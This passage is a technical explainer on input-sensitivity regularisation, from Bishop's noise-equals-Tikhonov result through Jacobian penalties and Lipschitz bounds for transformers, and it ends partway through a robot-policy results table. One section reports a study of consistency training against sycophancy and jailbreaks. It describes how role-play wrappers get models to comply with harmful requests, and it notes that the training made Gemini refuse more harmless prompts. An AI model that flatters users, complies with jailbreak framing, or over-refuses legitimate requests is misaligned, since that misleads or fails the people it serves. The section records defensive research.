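An older technique adds noise to the inputs but leaves the loss as it is, so the network has to predict the correct target from a noisy input. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does when the noise is small. (Tikhonov regularisers are penalties on the squared derivatives of a function.)

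Suppose the network has one output y(x), the target is t and the loss is the squared error. Let g be the gradient of y with respect to the input and H the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order, the error on the noisy input is

y(x + ε) − t ≈ (y(x) − t) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε.

Squaring this gives four terms that matter:

- (y(x) − t)², the ordinary loss,
- 2(y(x) − t) g·ε, which averages to zero,
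- (g·ε)², which averages to σ²‖g‖²,
- (y(x) − t) εᵀHε, which averages to σ²(y(x) − t) times the sum of the second derivatives ∂²y/∂xᵢ².

For a single output ‖g‖ is the same as ‖J(x)‖, so

average noisy loss ≈ (y(x) − t)² + σ²‖J(x)‖² + σ²(y(x) − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ².

Textbook accounts often drop the last term, which multiplies the residual y(x) − t by the curvature. (Bishop's printed equation has an extra factor of ½ there, which the expansion does not produce.) Unlike the Jacobian term, this term can be negative. If y(x) = x² and the input is 1, the slope and the second derivative are both 2. With a target of 5, the residual is −4 and noise changes the average loss by σ²(4 − 8) = −4σ². More upward curvature would reduce the loss further. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that if predictions are too high or too low on average, this term may encourage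 very large curvature.

Bishop's main result is that the term vanishes at the end of successful training. The network that minimises squared error predicts the average target for each input, and small noise shifts this prediction only by order σ². The residuals at a given input therefore average to order σ², and the term multiplies this average by another σ², which makes it negligible. Individual residuals may still be large. For example, if half the examples at some input have target 0 and half have target 1, the network outputs 0.5 and the residuals of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel.

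This argument requires plenty of data, a network flexible enough to represent the average target, and training that finds the minimum. Even then, the equivalence applies only to the final network. Earlier in training, when the residuals are large, noise and an explicit Jacobian penalty can push the weights in different directions.

For outputs between 0 and 1 trained with cross-entropy, Bishop finds that the noise penalty divides the squared slope of the output y by y(1 − y). If the output comes from a sigmoid, the result equals y(1 − y) times the squared slope of the sigmoid's input. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 at y = 0.5 and about 0.01 at y = 0.99, so noise mainly flattens the network where its output is near 0.5.

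Experiments on small networks agree well with the theory. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues compared noise with an explicit Jacobian penalty on MNIST and on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits:

| Training method | Error on MNIST | Error on USPS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.82% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 5.6% |
| Noise on the inputs | 1.33% | 4.85% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 4.85% |
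| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19% | 4.6% |

Adding noise to the inputs and penalising the Jacobian performed almost equally well, and both did better than weight decay. Combining them worked best, possibly because a Jacobian penalty computed at noisy points also discourages curvature.

### Denoising autoencoders

With Gaussian noise, the loss of a denoising autoencoder is the average of ‖r(x + ε) − x‖², where r(x) = g(f(x)) is the reconstruction and g stands for the decoder again. This is Bishop's setting with the clean input as the target. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, show that for small noise

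average denoising loss ≈ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²,

where J_r is the Jacobian of the reconstruction. They assume that r(x) approaches x as the noise shrinks, so the residual goes to zero and takes the curvature term with it.

This penalty covers both the encoder and the decoder, unlike the contractive penalty, because the noise enters before the encoder and the loss measures the error after the decoder. By the chain rule, J_r is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's. For example, if the encoder and decoder each have one input and one output, with slopes of 0.1 and 10 respectively, the squared slope is 0.01 for the encoder but 1 for the reconstruction. Shrinking the encoder's weights while enlarging the decoder's, which tied weights prevent in a contractive autoencoder, therefore doesn't reduce this penalty.

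A denoising autoencoder's representation can still be sensitive to noise, because the encoder can respond strongly to grey speckle as long as the decoder removes it from the reconstruction. Anyone who discards the decoder and keeps only f(x) therefore has no direct guarantee of local invariance.

The noise also teaches the autoencoder where real data are common. Under squared error, the best reconstruction is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. If real examples are more common to the left of a noisy point than to the right, this average lies to the left. Alain and Bengio prove that for small noise the best reconstruction is

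r(x) ≈ x + σ² × gradient of log p(x),

where p is the probability density of the data. The step from the input to its reconstruction therefore points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

For Gaussian data with mean 0 and variance v along one axis, the best reconstruction is exactly x × v/(v + σ²), while the approximation gives x × (1 − σ²/v). With v = 1 and σ² = 0.01, these are 0.9901x and 0.99x. Along an axis with variance 0.0025, the exact factor is 0.2, so the autoencoder removes most of any movement in that direction, much as a contractive autoencoder would.

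Alain and Bengio illustrated the result with a denoising autoencoder trained on 10,000 points along a spiral. They drew an arrow from each location in the plane towards its reconstruction, and the arrows pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral. Halfway between two arms, where there are no data, the arrows shrank to zero before changing direction. A low reconstruction error therefore does not prove that an input resembles the training data. Alain and Bengio selected two of the most visually appealing results from several training runs, so the plots do not show how reliably training succeeds.

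### Where the equivalence breaks down

*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) limits the density result to small Gaussian noise and squared error. With larger noise, the autoencoder learns a blurred version of the density. In the Gaussian example with σ² = v = 1, the exact reconstruction is 0.5x, but the small-noise approximation gives 0. Alain and Bengio point out that with very small noise, the autoencoder is never trained on inputs far from the data, so its arrows there may point in any direction.

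The identity can fail for strongly curved functions even when the noise seems small. The function sin(100x) has a slope of 100 at x = 0, so for σ = 0.1 the Jacobian term is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. But the function can't move more than 1 from its value of 0 there, and the true average squared change is 0.5. At the nearest peak the slope is 0, so the Jacobian term is 0, but the true average squared change is 1.5. A Jacobian penalty at the peak would therefore be zero despite this change, while a penalty based on noisy copies would include it because it compares values across a neighbourhood of width σ.

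Masking noise, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero, violates the assumptions. The change to a pixel of brightness xᵢ is either 0 or −xᵢ, so its average is not zero and its size depends on the image. If each pixel is masked with probability q, the variance of the change is q(1 − q)xᵢ². Even for a linear encoder, masking therefore penalises sensitivity to bright pixels most and does not penalise sensitivity to black pixels, which never change. This may help explain the gap between masking and Gaussian noise on the photographs in the contractive autoencoder experiments, which average sensitivity could not explain.

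### Consistency penalties in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pre-trained language model on a few thousand examples can give quite different results depending on the random seed. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tried to stabilise fine-tuning with a consistency penalty, a loss term that measures the distance between the network's outputs for an input and for an altered copy of it. Because the penalty doesn't use the target, Bishop's residual term does not arise. The penalty can't be negative, and it also works on unlabelled text.

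*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) looks for the small change to a text's embeddings that most alters the model's predicted probabilities, and penalises the resulting difference. The search takes one step of gradient ascent from a random starting point. A second component limits how much each update changes the model's predictions. With BERT, an early pre-trained language model, SMART raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%.

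The consistency penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, accuracy was 84.8% on MNLI and 70.8% on RTE, so most of the large improvement on RTE remained. With the penalty but without the limit on updates, accuracy was 85.4% on MNLI and 71.2% on RTE. Either component could apparently stabilise training on RTE, the small dataset, while the penalty contributed more than the limit on updates did on MNLI, the large one.

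Searching for a bad perturbation takes a lot of computation. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the search with a single random draw and called the method R3F. They estimate the computation for a training step at four forward passes, compared with at least six for SMART and three for ordinary fine-tuning. With a larger model, RoBERTa, the best R3F and SMART runs both reached 91.1% accuracy on MNLI. R3F also improved summaries, raising a score for word overlap with human summaries from 24.2 to 30.3 on a dataset of Reddit posts, but only from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles.

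Aghajanyan and colleagues also checked whether the penalty destroyed useful information. They fine-tuned a model to classify the sentiment of sentences, then trained a linear probe on its representations for each of six other tasks. R3F or a close variant gave the best result on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. In this setting, the model with the consistency penalty retained more information that other tasks could use.

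Noise-stability regularisation applies the idea to internal layers. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer and penalised the squared change at the output of that layer and every later one. By the noise-to-Jacobian identity, this is approximately a sum of Jacobian penalties. They fine-tuned a large version of BERT with 25 random seeds per task:

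| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Noise stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70.1 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 60.5 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 89.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 |

Noise stability had the best average on all four tasks, but given the spread between seeds, its lead over SMART is clear only on MRPC. On ordinary text, random noise evidently gave accuracy no worse than a worst-case search did, but these scores don't show which method resists an attacker better. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on ANLI, a collection of questions people wrote to mislead models, and it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%.

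All these methods perturb vectors, so most of the noisy copies don't correspond to real text. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, tried to keep the noise closer to the data. They found each example's nearest neighbours in the representation space and added noise only in directions towards them. However, the neighbours may differ in meaning from the original example, and the method cannot detect this.

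### Activation consistency training

More recent work replaces the noise with edits to the input text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies two failures in which a model responds well to a plain prompt but badly to an altered one. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's wrong opinion. In a jailbreak, text added around a harmful request, such as instructions to play an unscrupulous character, gets a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse.

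They trained on pairs of prompts. The clean prompt might be a multiple-choice question, and the wrapped prompt the same question after a remark that the user likes answer A, which is wrong. Activation consistency training makes the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those on the clean one. Its loss is

average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖².

Here h(wrapped) is the activation vector at layer l and position t in the model being trained, and h₀(clean) is the corresponding vector in the original model. The loss has the same form as the average in the noise-to-Jacobian identity, with a chosen edit in place of ε. The target comes from the original model and stays fixed, so the network can't lower the loss by shrinking its activations or making them all the same.

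The two prompts differ in length, so the method compares activations only over the longest sequence of tokens that ends both prompts. In the example, this includes the question but not the user's remark. The remark still affects the activations at these positions, because a language model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. In early experiments, training on all positions led to erratic behaviour. Training only on the shared ending was more stable, but it makes the method less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end.

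Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%. Activation consistency training reached 64%, well below full overwriting.

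### Matching activations or matching outputs

The main alternative is to match outputs. The model first answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues compared both approaches on five models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests.

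| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | Activations matched | Outputs matched | Jailbreaks succeeding: before | Activations matched | Outputs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
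| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

Matching activations and matching outputs reduced sycophancy about equally in the four Gemma models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, matching activations had almost no effect on sycophancy and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. Matching outputs reduced sycophancy more and left accuracy higher than matching activations did.

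Matching outputs was far more effective against jailbreaks than matching activations on every model. It also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On two sets of prompts that look dangerous but are not, Gemini originally answered 93.8% on average. This fell to 88.3% after matching activations and 75.5% after matching outputs. The sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so the smaller drop is uncertain. The researchers did not add the harmless examples that developers normally use to prevent excessive refusals. Applying both methods to Gemini gave nearly the same results as matching outputs alone.

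Irpan and colleagues expected activation consistency either to be too hard to train or to clearly beat output matching, and they report that neither happened. The two methods also change a model differently. As Gemma 3 4B learned to give matching answers, the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts increased. Training on activations hardly lowered the loss for matching answers. Consistent answers are therefore no evidence of a locally invariant representation, which matters to anyone who plans to probe the activations.

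Both methods take their targets from the model itself, which avoids training it on answers worse than its own. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it was instead trained to resist sycophancy with answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Results were mixed for jailbreaks, where the older answers came from the previous generation of models.

### What chosen edits add and what they cost

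Adding a sentence to a prompt introduces new tokens, and the Jacobian at the clean prompt has no entries for tokens that the prompt does not contain. A model could therefore be completely insensitive to small perturbations around every clean prompt and still change its answer when a user adds an opinion. Training on the edited prompt measures this change directly.

Edits also concentrate the penalty on the directions that matter. If an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, Gaussian noise puts on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length into any particular direction. Suppose a user's opinion moves the activations mainly along one direction. A noise penalty hardly acts on that direction unless the model is already extremely sensitive to it. The activations for a prompt with the opinion and the same prompt without it differ mainly along that direction, so a penalty on their difference acts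 mostly there.

Most importantly, editing the input lets a developer choose which differences the model should treat as irrelevant. Gaussian noise treats all directions alike, but a developer can pair prompts that differ in the user's opinion without pairing those that differ in the question. Developers make the same kind of choice when they apply paraphrase penalties to reward models.

The drawback is that someone has to know which changes to the input are irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues note that people still have to choose the clean prompts, remove those on which the model already behaves badly, and design the alterations. Without this filtering, training could make a model consistently unsafe. For their jailbreak data, they kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in wrapped form, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

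A model may also learn to ignore too much. Before a medical question, a user might say "I think the answer is A", which should not change the answer, or "I am allergic to penicillin", which should. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not test for it exhaustively. Training may also omit an edit that the model should ignore. Their evaluation included some jailbreaks that were absent from training, so the effect extends beyond the chosen examples, but an attacker can look for a wrapper that resembles none of them.

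## Computing sensitivity penalties in deep networks

Altered copies of an input show how a network responds only to the changes that a developer chose or drew at random. The Jacobian describes the response to every small change, but calculating its norm exactly takes a lot of computation in a deep network. Researchers therefore use substitutes that need less computation, which differ in what they control.

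### From one layer to many

Let Jₖ be the Jacobian of layer k with respect to that layer's own input. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with K layers is the product

J(x) = J_K × … × J₂ × J₁.

For a single sigmoid layer, the squared norm of the Jacobian is a sum with one term per unit. The squared norm of a product of layer Jacobians does not split up this way, because the effects of different units can cancel. Suppose the first layer maps a single input x to 3x and −3x, and the second layer adds them. The output is always 0, so the network's Jacobian is 0, although the squared norms of the two layers' Jacobians are 18 and 2.

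Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, avoids writing out J(x). One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output number with respect to all the inputs, which is one row of J(x). The exact penalty therefore takes ten backward passes for a classifier with ten classes, and 4,096 for an encoder whose representation has 4,096 numbers. Training must then differentiate again to find how each weight affects the penalty.

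### Penalising each layer separately

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* avoids this computation by penalising each layer separately. Gu and Rigazio turned to penalties after failing to defend a digit classifier with an autoencoder trained to remove adversarial perturbations from its inputs. For one small network, the autoencoder lowered the error on adversarial examples from 99.9% to 2.3%. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, even smaller perturbations were enough, and the average distortion fell from 0.084 to 0.049. They concluded that training should make the complete network insensitive to perturbations.

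Ideally, the loss would include the norm of J(x). Gu and Rigazio replaced it with a sum over layers and called the result a deep contractive network:

loss = error on the task + Σₖ λₖ‖Jₖ‖,

where the norms are Frobenius norms. Each term covers only one layer, so a closed formula like the contractive autoencoder's is available again and no additional backward passes per output are necessary.

The norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, so lowering every ‖Jₖ‖ lowers an upper bound on the network's sensitivity at the training example. However, the layer-wise penalty also discourages some networks whose overall Jacobian is small, like the one above whose output is always 0. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that the penalty limits what the network can learn.

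They tested the penalty on MNIST. A higher distortion in the table means that an attacker had to change the image more.

| Network | Test error: original | With penalty | Distortion: original | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

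The penalty raised the distortion needed to fool the networks by 8% to 27%, but the attacks still succeeded on every image. Training with Gaussian noise had much of the same effect. When Gu and Rigazio added noise to the input and all hidden layers of the network with 200 units per layer, the distortion needed to fool it rose to 0.099, and its test error was 2.0%, the same as with the penalty.

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) cites research that found layer-wise penalties reduced accuracy on clean images and made networks only marginally more robust.

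### Penalising the gradient of a single number

A network's loss is a single number, so one backward pass gives its complete gradient with respect to the input. Drucker and LeCun used this in 1991 for double backpropagation, which Hoffman and colleagues describe as the earliest attempt they know of to penalise large input derivatives. The training objective is

L + λ‖∂L/∂x‖²,

where L is the ordinary loss. The name refers to the second backward pass, which differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights. The cost does not depend on the number of outputs.

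To first order, a perturbation can raise the loss by at most its own length times ‖∂L/∂x‖. The penalty therefore limits the worst-case increase in the loss very close to a training example, but it has little effect where the network is already confident and correct. For a sigmoid output y with target 1 and cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss is (y − 1) times the gradient of the sigmoid's input. The square of this factor is 0.25 at y = 0.5 and 0.0001 at y = 0.99, so the penalty on the same slope is 2,500 times smaller at y = 0.99. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the network more confident without making it flatter.

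Penalising the gradient of the output itself avoids this problem. If the network has one output, such as a reward model's score, the Jacobian has a single row, so one backward pass is enough to compute its norm exactly. The Frobenius and spectral norms of a single row are equal.

### Penalising chosen directions

Tangent propagation, which Simard and colleagues introduced in 1992, and the manifold tangent classifier both penalise the sum of ‖J(x)u‖² over selected input directions u. The vector J(x)u gives the rate at which each output changes as the input moves along u. A forward pass can compute it by multiplying u by J₁, the result by J₂, and so on. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of directions and hardly depends on the number of outputs. To make a classifier insensitive to small shifts, an engineer can subtract an image from a slightly shifted copy and use the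 difference as u.

With 15 directions per digit, the penalty has no direct effect on the remaining 769 of the 784 dimensions. This is useful if the engineer wants invariance only to shifts, but an attacker can still use the unpenalised directions.

If u is Gaussian noise with variance 1 per entry, the average of ‖J(x)u‖² is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J(x), as in the noise-to-Jacobian identity.

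### The random-projection estimator

Hoffman and colleagues apply the randomness to the outputs rather than the inputs. Instead of computing every row of the Jacobian, they compute one random combination of the rows. For a network with C outputs z, each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of examples and keep the outputs.
2. For each example, draw C independent Gaussian numbers and divide them by their joint length. This gives a random vector v of length 1.
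3. Compute the single number v·z and run a backward pass to find its gradient with respect to the input, which is vᵀJ(x).
4. Multiply the squared length of this gradient by C, and average over the batch.
5. Add the average to the loss with weight λ/2 and run the usual backward pass to update the weights.

The estimate is unbiased: its average over draws of v equals the squared Frobenius norm. To see this, expand ‖vᵀJ‖² as the sum of v_a v_b (JJᵀ)_ab over all pairs of outputs a and b. When a and b differ, v_a v_b averages to zero, because flipping the sign of v_a alone gives an equally likely v. When a and b are the same, v_a² averages to 1/C, because the C squares have equal averages and add up to 1. The average of ‖vᵀJ‖² is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of JJᵀ divided by C. That sum is ‖J‖², so multiplying by C gives the squared Frobenius norm.

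The Jacobian from the earlier example has rows (2, 1) and (2, 0) and a squared norm of 9. A unit vector v = (cos θ, sin θ) gives the estimate 9 + 8 sin 2θ + cos 2θ. This averages 9 over all angles, but a single draw can give anything from 0.94 to 17.06.

Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of a single estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten outputs this is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be as large as 122% of the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 examples with similar norms reduces this to about 12%. The worst case occurs when all the sensitivity lies in one direction, as in encoder A. If there is one singular value for each output and they are all equal, every draw gives the exact value.

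In experiments on MNIST, a single projection per example gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long with this penalty as without it, and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. The exact method would need 1,000 backward passes per step on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used a random projection, and also found no loss of accuracy compared with the full norm. In its experiments with 2,000 training digits, penalising the Jacobian of the raw class scores worked somewhat better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities was the better predictor of test performance. These findings are compatible, since a good predictor need not be a good training target.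 When a network is very confident, its probabilities change little with the input, so training can reduce their Jacobian by enlarging the scores.

### Results on image classifiers

Hoffman and colleagues compared their penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The norms in the table are unsquared Frobenius norms, averaged over test images.

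| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty lowered the norm by a factor of about 30 on both datasets. It hardly affected accuracy on MNIST but reduced it by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had reused the MNIST settings without tuning. Dropout gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also the largest norm. The correlation between low sensitivity and low error therefore doesn't hold across all regularisers.

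A norm 30 times smaller does not imply a margin 30 times larger, because training may also have shrunk the differences between the class scores. Attacks measure the margin more directly. Hoffman and colleagues report that increasing λ could typically double the perturbation needed to fool a network, without much loss of accuracy.

On MNIST, networks with the Jacobian penalty withstood white noise better than those with weight decay or dropout. They also withstood two strong attacks better than networks with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. However, the adversarial training was weak because it used a one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas one of the test attacks took many steps and could change a pixel by up to 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against white noise and the stronger of the two attacks.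 Against the other attack, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results at high error rates.

These 2019 experiments used networks that are small by current standards. They show that an end-to-end Jacobian penalty is computationally practical and can enlarge margins, but not how it compares with a stronger form of adversarial training.

### Limiting the spectral norm of every layer

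All the penalties so far are soft. Training can accept a high sensitivity at some examples if this lowers the error enough, and nothing limits the sensitivity away from the training data. A hard constraint instead changes the weight matrices after each update so that their spectral norms stay below a fixed limit. It uses the inequality

Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ ‖W_K‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖,

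with spectral norms on the right. As Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, explain, this holds for fully connected and convolutional networks if the non-linear functions between the layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as ReLU and the sigmoid do. The bound covers every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

Programs usually find a matrix's largest singular value by power iteration. They repeatedly multiply a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the most sensitive direction. The amount of computation depends on the size of the matrix, not on the number of examples. Spectral normalisation then divides the matrix by this value. With a limit of 1, singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.25 and 0.125. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and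 colleagues (2025) also tested spectral capping, which reduces only the values above the limit. It would turn the same three values into approximately 1, 1 and 0.5.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, matters as well. With the recent optimiser Muon, every update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. If weight decay multiplies the weight matrix by (1 − ηλ) at each step, its spectral norm cannot grow beyond 1/λ, because at that point the decay removes as much as an update can add. The common optimiser AdamW does not guarantee such a limit. In 2,400 training runs with small networks, Muon reached lower losses and Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

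Hard limits can work well in shallow networks. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the adversarial perturbations grew.

### Why the product becomes loose

The product grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every layer has a spectral norm of 1.5, the bound is 7.6 for five layers, about 3,300 for 20 and about 640 million for 50. The network reaches this bound only if the most sensitive output direction of each layer matches the most sensitive input direction of the next, and the non-linear functions pass the change on without shrinking it.

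Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant of the pair is 1. The product of their spectral norms, an upper bound on this constant, is 10 × 10 = 100. For ten such pairs in a row, the constant is still 1, but the bound is 10²⁰.

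Setting the limit to 1 for every layer keeps the product at 1 but makes information harder to preserve. A direction that loses a fifth of its strength in each layer retains only 1.2% after 20 layers, and no later layer may amplify it. Some methods calculate tighter bounds, but Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ordinary networks, so no efficient general method is known.

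### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Language models are transformers, and their characteristic component, self-attention, does not fit the product formula. Self-attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens accessible to it. The weights come from dot products between the tokens' vectors, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1.

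Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The simplest case has one number xᵢ per token:

output for token i = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ),

where a is a fixed weight other than zero. If xᵢ = 0, all the exponents are zero and the token attends equally to all N tokens. The derivative of its output with respect to xᵢ is then

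a × (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance can be as large as we like, so no single number bounds the derivative.

For three tokens with values 0, s and −s, and with a = 1, the derivative for the first token is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. When s = 100, raising the first token from 0 to just 0.01 changes its attention weights from one third each to about 24%, 67% and 9%. Most of its attention moves to the distant token at 100, and its output rises from 0 to about 57.5.

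If the inputs have a limited size, a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but it depends on that limit. Two surveys, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), collect explicit bounds on this constant and note that they grow with input size and sequence length. A bound calculated for short prompts may therefore not hold for long ones.

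Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between two tokens' transformed vectors. If the two transformations also share their weights, the attention layer has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any magnitude. The upper bound on this constant still grows with the number of tokens, N, roughly in proportion to √N log N when changes are measured by Euclidean distance.

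### What a Lipschitz bound costs a transformer

Newhouse and colleagues kept dot-product attention but limited the size of its inputs. They removed layer normalisation, the usual step that rescales activations, and constrained the weights throughout training. They also divided the dot products by the vector length d instead of the usual √d, which makes attention less sensitive to changes in its inputs.

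The researchers also changed the residual connections. A transformer normally adds each block's output to its input, giving x + block(x). Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 12 such blocks in a row can reach 2¹² = 4,096. For a network with N layers, the researchers replaced the sum with a weighted average, (N − 1)/N × x + 1/N × block(x), which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does.

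The experiments tested transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. The weight limit applies to a rescaled version of each matrix's spectral norm.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Weight limit 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
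| Weight limit 8, soft capping | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Weight limit 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound has no practical value as a guarantee, because it keeps the output change below 1 only for input changes below 10⁻²⁶⁴, which are too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

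The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower than its bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The accuracy figures therefore reflect how much accuracy is lost by requiring a small bound that this method can prove. A transformer with a small true Lipschitz constant might be more accurate, but multiplying its layer bounds would not prove that the constant is small.

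Bounding the Lipschitz constant also reduced performance much less in a tiny model. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's works, with a Lipschitz bound below 2, had a lower loss than a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

### A Jacobian penalty for a robot policy

Soft penalties remain practical for large models because they need no bound that holds for every input. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applies a soft penalty to a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Such a model can fail when the camera shifts or something blocks part of the image.

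The model is a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of an action a in response to an observation s. During reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries tasks and receives rewards for success, the researchers added the penalty

average of min(‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G_max)

with a weight of 0.005. The log-probability of an action is a single number, so its gradient takes only one backward pass. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π itself. Since a probability is at most 1, limiting the first also limits the second. (The argument does not carry over to probability densities for continuous movements, which can exceed 1.)

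The clamp G_max prevents a few extreme examples from dominating training. But where the squared gradient exceeds G_max, the penalty is constant and its derivative is zero, so it does not train the network to be less sensitive at the most sensitive observations, where a reduction would matter most.

Zhang and colleagues also found that gradients with respect to the pixels took too much time and memory to compute. They instead used the gradient with respect to embeddings inside the model, so the penalty does not cover the earlier layers that process the image. A small change to the image could still cause a large change in the embeddings.

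The table gives the policy's success rates, in per cent, in a simulator with five kinds of image disturbance. It compares the policy with RIPT-VLA, an earlier method for training such policies by reinforcement learning, and with OpenVLA-OFT, the model both build on.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted image | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
| Rotated image | 75.1 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
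| Changed colours | 95.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
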